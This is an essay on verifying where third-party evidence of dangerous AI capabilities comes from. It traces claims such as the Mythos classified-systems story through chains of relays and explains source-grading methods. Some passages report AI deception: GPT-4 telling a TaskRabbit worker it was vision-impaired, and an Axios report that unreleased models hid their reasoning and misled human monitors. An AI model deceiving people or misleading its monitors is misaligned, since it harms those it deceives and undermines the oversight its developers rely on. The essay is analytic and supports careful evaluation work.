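# Verifying Where Third-Party Evidence of Dangerous AI Capabilities Comes From

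## What counts as evidence of a dangerous capability, and what its provenance is

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a person make a biological weapon. A claim that a model has such a capability can determine whether a company releases the model or a government restricts it. The people who make those decisions have seldom seen the model demonstrate the capability. They rely on an account that started with someone who ran a test, worked at the company, or read a log file, and that passed through several other people before it reached them. Verifying where the evidence comes from means tracing the account back to whoever made the first observation, and then deciding how much to rely on that observation.

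An announcement about encryption shows why it can be hard to count the sources behind a claim. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The same day, the NSA issued a second statement jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that this statement repeated the news and added that it posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Late that evening, eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, issued a statement of support (*Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, 2026). The public had now heard the same news in three statements, but these may not be three independent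 sources.

All three statements trace back to disclosures by AI companies, at least two of them if the NSA used the plural deliberately, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. The NSA has cryptographers who may well have checked the work, but the agencies did not claim a separate finding. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, they assessed the matter together with the companies involved. The eight companies endorsed the government's advice to adopt newer encryption standards, which doesn't mean they reported seeing a model weaken the old ones. Some of the eight may even have made the original disclosures, in which case the government was repeating their own claims with its authority added.

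Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, also wrote on social media, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." His account was secondhand. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical attack against lattice cryptography, a family of methods that protects sensitive data online, and many readers probably assumed that this was the discovery he meant. Matishak and Martin could not establish that it was, and they noted that the NSA's new guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

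### The terms

A capability claim is a statement that a named AI system can do a named thing under stated conditions. The December announcement does not meet this definition because the agencies named no model, encryption method or conditions. Anthropic's account of its own research comes much closer. The company reports that unreleased versions of its Claude models found a new theoretical method against a known class of mathematical problems, and that the method permits no practical attack today. An outside cryptographer can try to refute that claim, but nobody can refute the agencies' claim until someone supplies the missing details.

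Third-party evidence about a system is evidence produced by someone other than its developer or the person who must judge it. Who delivers the evidence doesn't matter, so a developer's finding reported in an NSA press release is not third-party evidence.

The provenance of a piece of evidence is the record of who first observed something, how they observed it, and who then passed the report on. The person or body that made the observation or ran the test is the origin. Anyone who passes the report on without having made the observation is a relay. A careful relay helps the reader by naming the origin. A body can be both, as the NSA would be if it repeated the companies' results and had rerun part of the mathematics itself.

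Circular reporting happens when a claim from one origin reaches a reader by several routes and so appears to have several sources. The standard example is the set of forged papers about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. Italian military intelligence released them in 2001, and other countries' agencies then cited them to their own governments. Carelessness alone can cause circular reporting. Laundering is passing a weak or self-interested claim through a more respected intermediary to hide its origin. Marketers call one version of this "trading up the chain". They plant a story in a minor outlet, wait for a bigger one to repeat it, then cite the bigger one. The December statements partly resemble circular reporting, but they are not laundering, because the NSA explicitly attributed the discoveries to AI companies, although it did not name the companies.

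### The kinds of evidence that arrive

A test by an outside evaluator is usually the best evidence available. The evaluator can report how many times one version of a model attempted a task with certain prompts and tools, and how many times it succeeded. A success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions. A failure proves much less, because results also depend on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to get a model to show what it can do. A better-equipped team might later succeed with the same model.

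The phrase "an outside evaluator found" can also describe several kinds of work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes assessors who check the developer's own work, assessors who apply their own methods, and assessors who provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Provenance depends on whether the assessor ran any tests. An assessor who reads the developer's documents and finds the reasoning sound has added a judgement, possibly a very good one, but the observation still comes from the developer.

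METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of Anthropic's report and a good deal of other non-public data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This partial disagreement deserves attention because the reviewers had access to so much information. But they had that access with Anthropic's permission, and any error in Anthropic's data that METR missed would now affect both organisations' conclusions.

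Reports of misuse come from AI laboratories and security firms, and their great advantage over tests is that they describe what somebody did with a model in practice. A laboratory can read what the attacker typed into its model but may not know what happened at the target, while a security firm can examine the target's machines but often has to infer that a model was involved. Neither can easily show that the attacker would have failed without the model, which is usually what a government wants to know. Both also have a commercial interest, since the firm sells defences and the laboratory sells the model, and a laboratory writing about its own model is not a third party, however candid the report.

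Insiders can reveal the existence of things that outsiders have no way to see. In late 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had concealed how they reached their answers or had produced misleading explanations for human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarised the story and the companies' replies. In the replies it quoted, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements and Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe; neither disputed the accounts. Two dozen sources is a large number for a story of this kind, but colleagues share meetings and message channels, so the sources may be describing two dozen tests or the same few. An insider who only heard about a test from someone else is a relay. Insiders also only partly fit the definition of a third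 party, because the developer employs them but they do not speak for it.

A government intelligence assessment may rest on material that nobody else has, such as classified tests or intercepted messages. The public generally sees the conclusion but not the evidence behind it, so readers have little reason to trust the assessment more than they already trust the agency. Several agencies may also sign the same assessment without each having done its own analysis.

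When a press story relies on unnamed people, it helps to count how many times the claim was passed on before it reached the reader. In December 2026 the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reported that the two companies' defences stood at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale written by the Rand Corporation, a research institute. Daily Sabah was carrying a Reuters summary of a *Financial Times* report. The *Financial Times* cited two people familiar with the matter, who were describing security assessments that somebody else may have written. Reuters added that it could not independently verify the report. That disclaimer, which readers tend to skip as boilerplate, is among the most useful sentences in the article because it shows that Reuters was only relaying the claim. The claim is about the companies' security rather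 than what a model can do, but news outlets relay capability stories in the same way.

A screenshot or transcript is the easiest evidence on this list to fake, since anyone can type one, though it looks like a direct observation. Even a real one shows a single output, without the number of earlier attempts and often without preceding instructions that were cropped out. It is still useful because it is specific. If it includes the full prompt, someone with access to the same model can try it.

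### Four questions that people run together

People who ask whether a report is "credible" may be asking any of four questions. The first is whether the source is reliable, meaning that it has been right before and was in a position to know. The second is whether the report is authentic, meaning that it came from its apparent source and nobody has altered it. The third is whether the report is independent of the others, meaning that if the claim is false, an error in one report doesn't make an error in another more likely. A second report corroborates the first only if the two are independent. The fourth is whether the claim is true.

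In a hypothetical case, a transcript appears online in which a chatbot writes code for breaking into a popular make of router. The account that posted it is a week old, so the source's reliability is unknown. The developer finds the same conversation, word for word, in its logs, so the transcript is authentic. Two news sites run the story, both working from the original post, so their reports are not independent of it or of each other. An engineer tries the code, which works on routers with software from five years ago but fails on anything newer, so the claim that it breaks into these routers is partly true. In this case, none of the four properties (reliability, authenticity, independence and truth) could have been inferred from the others.

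Authenticity and truth are probably the pair that people confuse most often, because proving that a document is genuine feels like proving what it says. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* recounts how, in June 2026, a journalist accurately quoted a US senator on what an Anthropic model had done to classified systems, then had to explain that the quote had lost its context on social media. A reliable source can also be wrong and an unreliable one right, which is why intelligence services grade the source and the content on separate scales.

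### Two ways of being wrong

Someone who receives a capability claim can err by acting on it when it is false or dismissing it when it is true. Evaluators use related terms for errors in tests. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define a false negative as a dangerous capability that exists but goes undetected, and a false positive as a case where evaluators overestimate one. This section is about errors in decisions, because a mistaken test result does little harm until someone relies on it.

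Acting on a false claim hurts the developer, which loses sales and reputation, and its uninvolved customers. A June 2026 order shows how far this kind of harm can spread. The US government told Anthropic to limit two models to US citizens, and the company shut both off for everyone because it could not check nationalities, according to Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (a headline that repeats the senator's line as fact). Acting on a false claim also later hurts whoever gives the next warning, because an official who has acted on a bad report will be harder to persuade.

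Dismissing a true claim mostly hurts people who never heard it. The NSA warned, for example, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they have the means. If the warning is sound and a hospital ignores it, the patients whose records were collected bear the loss, perhaps years later, and no upgrade will make those records private again. Timing probably biases decisions, because an official who shuts down a harmless model will hear from an angry company within the hour, whereas one who shelves a sound warning may have changed jobs before anyone notices.

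Claims with a single source are the most tempting to dismiss. Asking for a second source is often sensible, but a fixed rule would reject every true discovery at first, when it has only one. If only a handful of people can use the model, there may be no second source for months. A single report from someone who ran the test can also be better evidence than ten articles derived from one rumour.

### Why claims about AI are hard to trace

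Part of the difficulty is lack of access. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (August 2026) relayed a report that Anthropic had developed two successors to Claude Mythos 5, then its strongest disclosed model, and that its staff were making heavy use of the more capable one. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an observation about such a model unless the company gives them access. Outside evaluators who do get access to a company's model often get what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, meaning they can question the model and read its answers but cannot examine its inner workings. They also tend to get only days with a model when they would want weeks. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

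Confidentiality can also keep evidence from readers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers know roughly what kind of gap there is. Redaction on that scale is not inevitable. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which four companies took part, METR could state that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text noted. Many evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and one without METR's terms might be unable to disclose that evidence is missing.

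Changes to models also make tests hard to repeat. An assessor may need a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, and Frontier Model Forum concedes that these are often difficult to get. Even the same version can answer the same prompt differently each time. A developer that replaces a model may unintentionally make earlier claims about it impossible to check, which is why Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a version after its successor arrives. Classified findings are even harder to check. The people who ran the June 2026 exercise behind the senator's remark have published nothing that an outsider could verify. The public learned of it from the senator, who was retelling what a general had told him, and from one unnamed official who spoke to the Associated Press (The Next Web, 2026).

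## Tracing a claim back to its origin

Tracing a capability claim means working backwards from the version received, one citation at a time, until every chain of citations ends. Some chains end with a person who ran or watched the test, and others end where an outsider can go no further. The work is mostly clerical and goes wrong mainly when people skip steps, so it helps to follow a fixed order.

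### The procedure

An investigator first writes down the system, its version, the task, the conditions and the success rate exactly as the claim states them, leaving a blank for anything it omits, however obvious the answer seems. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) would add the state of the developer's safeguards during the test and the comparator, which is whatever the result is better or worse than. Breaking into a network in hours is remarkable if skilled people need weeks, but much less so if an ordinary scanning program needs ten minutes.

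The verifier next collects the reports and their dates, including reports that dispute the claim, and saves copies because web pages change. Chatbots can repeat planted claims, so their answers are useful only for finding other pages. The verifier also notes what each report relies on, which may be a document, a named person, an unnamed person, another outlet or nothing.

The next step is to draw a citation graph, in which each report or person is a point and an arrow runs from each point to whatever it relies on. Suppose five newspapers report that a model can open a certain electronic lock. Three credit a news agency, the fourth credits one of those three, and the fifth credits nobody. The agency's story credits a researcher's talk. The five reports therefore lead to only two endpoints. One is the researcher, who is the origin if she ran the test herself. The other is the fifth newspaper,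 which is a dead end until someone asks it for its source.

Tracing a claim means following every branch to its end and reading the cited source itself instead of relying on the citing report's description of it. It also means logging each change of wording verbatim, because a paraphrase in the log adds another change. Qualifiers can disappear even inside the document that first publishes a result. Samadi's example is OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-4o model, which labeled the model's persuasive ability "Medium". Quoting only the label changes the claim, because OpenAI explained below it that the model's written persuasion had only "marginally" crossed the threshold for that rating and that its voice persuasion rated low.

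A branch is finished when it reaches someone who ran the test or saw the result first-hand, or when the next link is a person nobody will name, a document nobody will release, or a statement with no source. The whole search can stop when new reports only cite sources already on the graph, or earlier if no likely answer would change the decision.

A dead end needs as careful a record as a success. The entry should give the last known holder of the claim, the people you asked and their replies, what would reopen the branch, and why it ended. The reason matters because if a general won't discuss a classified test, there may well have been one, whereas a website that never had a source probably has nothing to add. The claim could still be true, but the reader is trusting the last person on the branch and has to judge separately how far that person deserves trust.

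### How Mythos "broke into" classified systems

The June 2026 claim about Anthropic's Mythos model is good practice because most of the chain is public but the most important part isn't. The earliest public version is a remark Senator Mark Warner made on 11 June. He is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, but he was speaking at an open Banking Committee hearing. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, one from a technology trade association and three from policy institutes. General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command, was not among them, so no witness could speak for the NSA. PBS offered live video of the hearing with Huamani's *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* (2026), so anyone can check Warner's words against a recording, but not Rudd's.

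In *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7, Warner attributed to Rudd the statement that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and needed hours rather than weeks. The statement doesn't mention a test, and it leaves most of the claim sheet blank. The system is Mythos, but Warner gave no version. The task is breaking in, which could mean anything from finding a flaw to reading secret files. He gave no conditions, and "almost all" is a success rate without a total. The comparison with weeks seems to be with human testers, though he didn't specify that.

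Warner heard the claim privately from Rudd, a general who runs two large organisations and probably learned the result from his staff. If so, Rudd was also passing it on, and the claim originated with the people who ran the exercise. Whatever they knew about methods and targets had been lost by the time Warner spoke in public. He was making an argument about policy, so he wasn't trying to preserve those details. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of Warner's remark, in which he thanks God that the model belonged to Anthropic and warns against relying on voluntary testing by a less ethical company.

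The Economist printed the quotation on 14 June, in an article on the US government's export controls on Anthropic's models. Its sentence, which Paganini reproduced, made clear that Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him. The article left out the setting and Warner's argument for mandatory testing. It correctly identified Warner by his Intelligence Committee post, but Paganini then placed the hearing in that committee. This small mistake makes the remark sound as if it came from an intelligence inquiry. The Economist had also compared AI with encryption just before the quotation, and Virtual Uncle appears to have attributed that comparison to Warner.

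The article drew little attention for a week. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* recounts how, over the weekend of 20 and 21 June, social media users recast the quotation as "NSA confirms" a breach. This was the most damaging change in the chain because it removed Warner and turned a senator's recollection of a private conversation into an agency announcement. The NSA had confirmed nothing, and it declined to comment when the Associated Press asked a few days later.

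News sites made their own changes to the claim. Lenta.ru's Russian report, *Нейросеть взломала засекреченные данные Агентства национальной безопасности США* ("Neural network hacked classified data of the US National Security Agency", 2026), changed "systems" to "data" in its headline and left Rudd out of its summary. Mishra's *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours* (2026) kept "almost all" in the text but dropped "almost" from the headline. Her item, on the news app Inshorts, credited The Economist and directed readers to RT for more. If she worked from RT's version, the claim passed from the testers to her readers through at least five relays: Rudd, Warner, The Economist, RT and Inshorts.

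Some additions made the story more believable. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that the model had penetrated nearly every classified system "it was tested against". The quoted phrase isn't in Warner's remark. It is a sensible guess at what Rudd meant, but it changes the claim a great deal. Success against most of five selected systems would fit the new wording and would be far less alarming than success against most US classified systems. Readers who saw only this version could not have known that the phrase had been added.

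### Tracing the correction

Corrections need tracing too. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, wrote on X on 21 June that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally. Straight Arrow reproduced his explanation: "It surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions." He added that he should have included caveats. The word "surely" shows that Joshi was inferring how such a result must have come about, and he cited nobody who had seen it.

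Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* then reported the inference as fact. It changed Joshi's "other tools" to "other defensive tools" and his "very particular conditions" to simulated ones. It also wrongly dated the test to 11 June, the day of the hearing. That error put the test one day before the government's order against Anthropic's models and made it look like the reason for the order. Chomsky's headline for Defence Industry Europe made the same connection: *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* after Mythos 5 penetrates NSA systems.

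People were reassured most by the report that the break-in was an internal test, in which a red team (authorised attackers who look for weaknesses in their own organisation's defences) used Mythos on government networks. Straight Arrow credited this to the International Business Times. The matching account in IBTimes UK states it as fact without naming a source. Virtual Uncle went further, saying the "credible reading" was that the test used replicas of the classified networks, and also gave no source. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) handles the red-team account better. It notes that the account is missing from The Economist's article, calls it plausible, and leaves it as an open question.

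Better support arrived within days, but from unnamed sources. Joshi posted again, saying a US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd and that the work was red-teaming of internal networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relayed the post. On 23 June an official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run tests through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected organisations. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. This may have been the same official who spoke to Joshi. Neither account describes the official as a participant in the exercise.

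The Associated Press account therefore supports "found flaws within hours" and leaves open whether the model ever used them. Some readers will have taken it to mean that the model broke into nothing, but the official did not say that. Both speakers also had motives that could have biased what they said. Warner wanted mandatory testing, and an official is unlikely to want headlines about defenceless classified networks. The internal test probably happened, since two accounts from officials describe one and the NSA was already using the model, but the debunkers had presented it as settled when there was still very little public evidence for it.

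The correction then spread much as the claim had. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reprinted the Associated Press text. The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* summarised it with clear credit. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic's Mythos Finds Critical Flaws in Classified US Systems* did the same but mistakenly called Glasswing a government initiative. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* presented Warner as "another witness" to the model's powers, though he had witnessed only a conversation. *Mythos NSA Hack Claim Goes Viral*, a story on the site Yellow, referred to The Economist's article only as "a widely shared policy briefing", which makes that article hard for readers to find.

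The accounts still disagree about details that Warner never gave:

| Missing detail | How later accounts filled it |
|---|---|
| Version of the model | Mythos 5 (Chomsky); Mythos Preview (TechRadar) |
| Owner of the systems | The NSA (Tom's Hardware); the NSA and Cyber Command (Paganini); the US government, with no agency specified (KIRO 7) |
| Kind of target | Replicas (Virtual Uncle); internal networks (Joshi's official, in Defense One) |
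| Meaning of "broke into" | Finding vulnerabilities, with exploitation left open (KIRO 7) |

The CyberSec Guru wrote on 21 June that it could find no incident report, technical bulletin or vulnerability disclosure behind the claim, and the officials' later accounts included none. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) adds that Anthropic has not disclosed the findings. Outsiders still don't know how many systems the red team tried, what access it started with, how much the human testers did, or how long they would have needed without the model.

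A short dead-end entry for late June 2026 could record that Warner's account was traced only as far as Rudd, who has made no public statement, and the correction only as far as one or two unnamed officials. It could add that the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment on 23 June. Testimony from Rudd or a short summary of the test from the NSA would allow both accounts to be traced further. Until then, the evidence supports repeating only that an unnamed US official says Mythos found vulnerabilities in sensitive government systems within hours during a test, and that a senator recalls the head of the NSA describing a stronger result.

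### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

People were leaving out the test conditions when they retold AI test results well before Mythos existed. In March 2023 OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-4 that included an experiment by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. GPT-4 exchanged messages with a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. It wanted help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

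Vice reported in a headline that GPT-4 had hired an unwitting worker by posing as a vision-impaired human, and many people retold the story as if GPT-4 had thought of the trick and carried it out alone. In the evaluator's own account, GPT-4 had much more human help. A researcher suggested using TaskRabbit, and operated the site for GPT-4 because it had no web browser. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out this help in June 2023, after going back to the evaluator's material.

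The claim that GPT-4 lied holds up when traced. The model composed the excuse after the researchers had prompted it to reason out loud, and its reasoning included the point that it should not reveal it was a robot. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a person in a conversation that humans had set up, but poor evidence that it could find and manage a helper by itself. The evaluator's overall finding, which many retellings omitted, was that the model was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without help.

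### How citations create authority

In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (BMJ, 2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg measured how a whole field comes to believe something, which two anecdotes cannot show. He picked one belief about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis, that patients' muscles produce and are injured by beta amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. He then collected all the English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the belief and mapped the citations among them.

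The graph's 242 papers and 675 citations formed 220,553 separate paths supporting the belief. The number is so large because paths multiply. If a new paper cites three reviews, each of which cites the same three older reviews, and each of those cites one experiment, then nine paths lead from the new paper to a single observation. Another layer of three reviews makes it 27. A reader who starts anywhere in such a literature will keep finding support for the belief, even if none of it is new.

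Greenberg sorted the distortions into citation bias, amplification and invention. Citation bias meant ignoring papers that weakened the belief. Four supportive papers, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the citations to the original data, and six critical papers received the other 6%. Amplification came from papers that repeated the belief without adding data, as most of the articles about Mythos did. Invention included citing a paper for something it did not contain and citing a hypothesis as fact. He found the same distortions in grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where researchers sometimes used them to justify requests for money.

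The study covers a single belief, which Greenberg chose himself, so it can't show how common the problem is. A distorted network also doesn't prove a belief wrong. But the study does show that authors can build an impressive body of support from very few observations without anyone forging a result.

### Tracing the evidence on biological weapons

In November 2023 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, similarly tried to trace a claim about AI by hand. *Propaganda or Science*, posted on the forum LessWrong, followed the citations on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to release openly, partly because they might help people make biological weapons.

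1a3orn concluded that none of the citations gave good evidence for this. Apart from some statements by Anthropic, they all traced back to one exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. The exercise had no comparison group, such as students using only a search engine, so it could show that chatbots produced alarming answers but not that they gave the students anything they couldn't have found otherwise. 1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements the best of the evidence, though outsiders couldn't see the data from the tests behind them. A citation graph would end at those statements, which is a fairly good place for it to end because Anthropic had run the tests itself.

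1a3orn also accused Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had funded most of the criticised papers, of paying for research that would always reach the same conclusion. A citation graph can't show whether this accusation about the foundation's motives is true.

People who worry about biological risk reply to this kind of audit in two ways. First, researchers may withhold their most persuasive results because publishing them could help an attacker, so we would expect little public evidence even if the danger were real. Second, the policy question also concerns future models, and a weak experiment on an old model reveals little about them. Both replies are reasonable, but neither strengthens the 2023 citations, which 1a3orn found to be weak. A paper that relies on secret evidence or a forecast can say so, so that readers can judge whether to accept it.

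Two studies published soon afterwards included the missing comparison groups. In January 2024 the Rand Corporation reported that teams' plans for a fictional biological attack were not significantly more viable when they used a language model than when they used the internet alone. The same month, OpenAI reported a trial with 100 participants in which access to GPT-4 brought small gains in accuracy that were not statistically significant. Both trials used models of the GPT-4 generation, so neither shows what a later model can do.

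## Judging and grading the source

After tracing a claim to a person or organisation, the reader has to decide how far to trust that source. Many intelligence services record this judgement using the Admiralty code, or NATO system, which the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War. Each grade combines a letter for the reliability of the source with a number for the credibility of the information.

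### The Admiralty code

The table paraphrases NATO's 2003 definitions, which Valentina Dragos posted on an online forum. NATO has since revised the wording but still uses both scales.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources: certainly from a different source than the existing information |
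| B | Usually reliable: right before, with some doubt in a particular case | 2 | Probably true: independence uncertain, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, deserves some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: too little confirmation, but no conflict with the known pattern |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with the known pattern |
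| E | Unreliable: has proved unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier information or conflicts sharply with the pattern |
| F | Cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

Analysts must judge the letter and the number separately. An F or a 6 means that the analyst doesn't know, so neither is the bottom grade. An agency gives an F to a distinguished cryptographer it has never used before, and gives an E only to a source with a bad record.

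An analyst starts by identifying the claim and its source. In June 2026, for example, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in sensitive government systems within hours during a test. The source to grade is the official, since the Associated Press only relayed the account.

She then chooses the letter. An outsider who doesn't know the official's name can't tell how often that person has been right, so the letter is F. The reporter presumably does know the name and might fairly choose B, so readers need to know who assigned a grade to interpret it.

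She ignores the letter while choosing the number. A 1 requires certainty that the confirming account comes from someone other than the original source. The official who spoke to The Economist's Shashank Joshi may have been that source, so she can't give the claim a 1. The claim does fit what people already knew about the model, so she gives it a 3, which makes the full grade F3.

The same analyst gives an F4 to Senator Warner's stronger version, in which the model "broke into" almost all classified systems. She chooses F because she has no record of how accurately he retells private briefings, and 4 because his version conflicts with what Joshi's official said. The numbers rank the two versions sensibly, but neither grade shows that Warner was repeating a conversation or that nobody has described the official as a participant in the test.

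### How the code works in practice

Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that people using the code mostly gave matching grades, such as A1, B2 and C3. Some matching is natural, because good sources tend to supply good information. But Miron and colleagues reported ten years later that graders may use the source's reliability as a cue for the information's credibility. When a grader chooses the number to match the letter, a reader who sees "B2" wrongly believes that the grader checked the information as well as the source.

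B2 is reportedly the most common grade. In *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, Irwin and Mandel (2019) suggested that graders are comfortable choosing it because it marks a report as valuable without making them look overconfident. They also criticised the vague definitions. NATO attaches no percentage to "usually reliable", so one grader may use it for a source that is right six times in ten and another for a source that is right nine times in ten.

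People who receive the grades interpret them inconsistently too. In 1975 Samet had US Army captains first choose which of two camps the enemy was more likely to attack, based on reports with different grades, and then assign a probability to each grade. In a third of cases a captain's two answers contradicted each other or left the order of the grades unclear, and nearly all the captains were inconsistent at least once.

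A more recent experiment with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts found that the ranking of two reports can depend on the question asked. The analysts rated an E1 report (worst source, best information) as more likely to be accurate than an A5 report (best source, worst information), but they rated the information in the A5 report as more trustworthy. A repeat with 175 members of the public also found that A5 was rated more trustworthy, but found no clear difference on accuracy. An official who asks whether a report is "trustworthy" may therefore get an answer about its source rather than its accuracy.

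One criticism of the code has weakened. Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu reported in 2023 that analysts gave less stable answers when the letter and number disagreed. Later researchers suspected that the scoring formula had produced this result, because it gave lower error scores to extreme ratings, and analysts tend to give extreme ratings when the letter and number match. With a different formula, the pattern disappeared in both the new experiments and the 2023 data. Some comparisons still supported the original finding, so the question is open.

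The definition of grade 2 creates a more serious problem for anyone checking an AI claim, because it lets a grader call information "probably true" based on many earlier reports even when those reports may not be independent. A grader who received the four newspaper stories about the electronic lock, all derived from one researcher's talk, could follow the rule and give a 2 to a claim that only one person had made. Readers who then receive the grade can't see the four stories, so they would find it hard to spot the mistake.

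Surprising reports also get worse numbers. A report gets a 4 or 5 if it conflicts with the known pattern, which for AI is what last year's models could do. An accurate first report of a new capability could therefore easily look "improbable". A grader can reduce the problem by asking whether the claim conflicts with tests of the same model, and by giving a 6 if no such tests exist.

### What US analysts must say about a source

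The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, asks analysts to describe their sources in words. Its Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a citation wherever a judgement depends on a source. The citation should point to the most original source in usable form. The directive also calls for a source descriptor, a brief account of what makes the source more or less credible. The descriptor may cover the source's access, motivation, expertise and possible bias, whether anyone has validated the source, how old the information is, and whether somebody may be trying to deceive the analyst.

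Several of the smaller rules would have helped with the Mythos story. An analyst who substantially changes a descriptor taken from an intelligence report must indicate and explain the change. Agencies must keep a record of sources that may disappear, such as web posts and phone calls, for at least a year. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement about all the sources, including which ones "are meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". In that statement, the analyst assesses how much weight to give agreement between reports, which an Admiralty grade does not cover.

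Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to separate the information they received from their own assumptions and judgements, and to state likelihood separately from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, with "likely" meaning 55 to 80%, while confidence depends on the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. An analyst could write that Mythos likely found flaws within hours, then say in a separate sentence that her confidence is low because the account came from one or two unnamed officials. Critics point out that the two are related near the extremes, since an estimate of 99% leaves little room for low confidence, but the likelihood of most disputed AI claims is far from the extremes.

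Readers often disagree about whether a report meets these standards. When researchers had trained raters score hypothetical intelligence reports, individual scores were unreliable, but scores averaged across raters had good to excellent reliability. The researchers advised using at least three raters. An agency judging an important AI claim could ask three people to assess the source before they talk to one another.

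The public seldom benefits from any of this, because ODNI directs agencies to remove sourcing information from these products before publishing them. The original version of a published assessment may have had excellent source descriptions.

### A source note for an AI claim

The directives adapt well to AI if the description also covers the commercial relationship between the source and the developer. A source note for a capability claim can be a short paragraph that answers seven questions:

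- Access: did the source run the test, watch it, read the results or hear about them from someone else?
- Method: what did the source do to reach the conclusion, and on which version of the model?
- Motive: what does the source gain if people believe the claim, and lose if it proves false?
- Record: how many of the source's earlier claims did somebody else confirm or refute?
- Payment: who funded the work, including any free computing or access to the model?
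- Veto: who could block, delay or edit publication?
- Withholding: what did the source leave out, and did it disclose the gap?

A source's interest in a claim doesn't disprove the claim. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) disclose that Google's support made their project possible and that the paper does not necessarily represent Google's views. Google develops the kind of model outside evaluators want to access, so its support belongs in the note. A source can also have conflicting interests. Amazon, which figures in the dispute over the June 2026 order, has invested in Anthropic and sells models that compete with Anthropic's.

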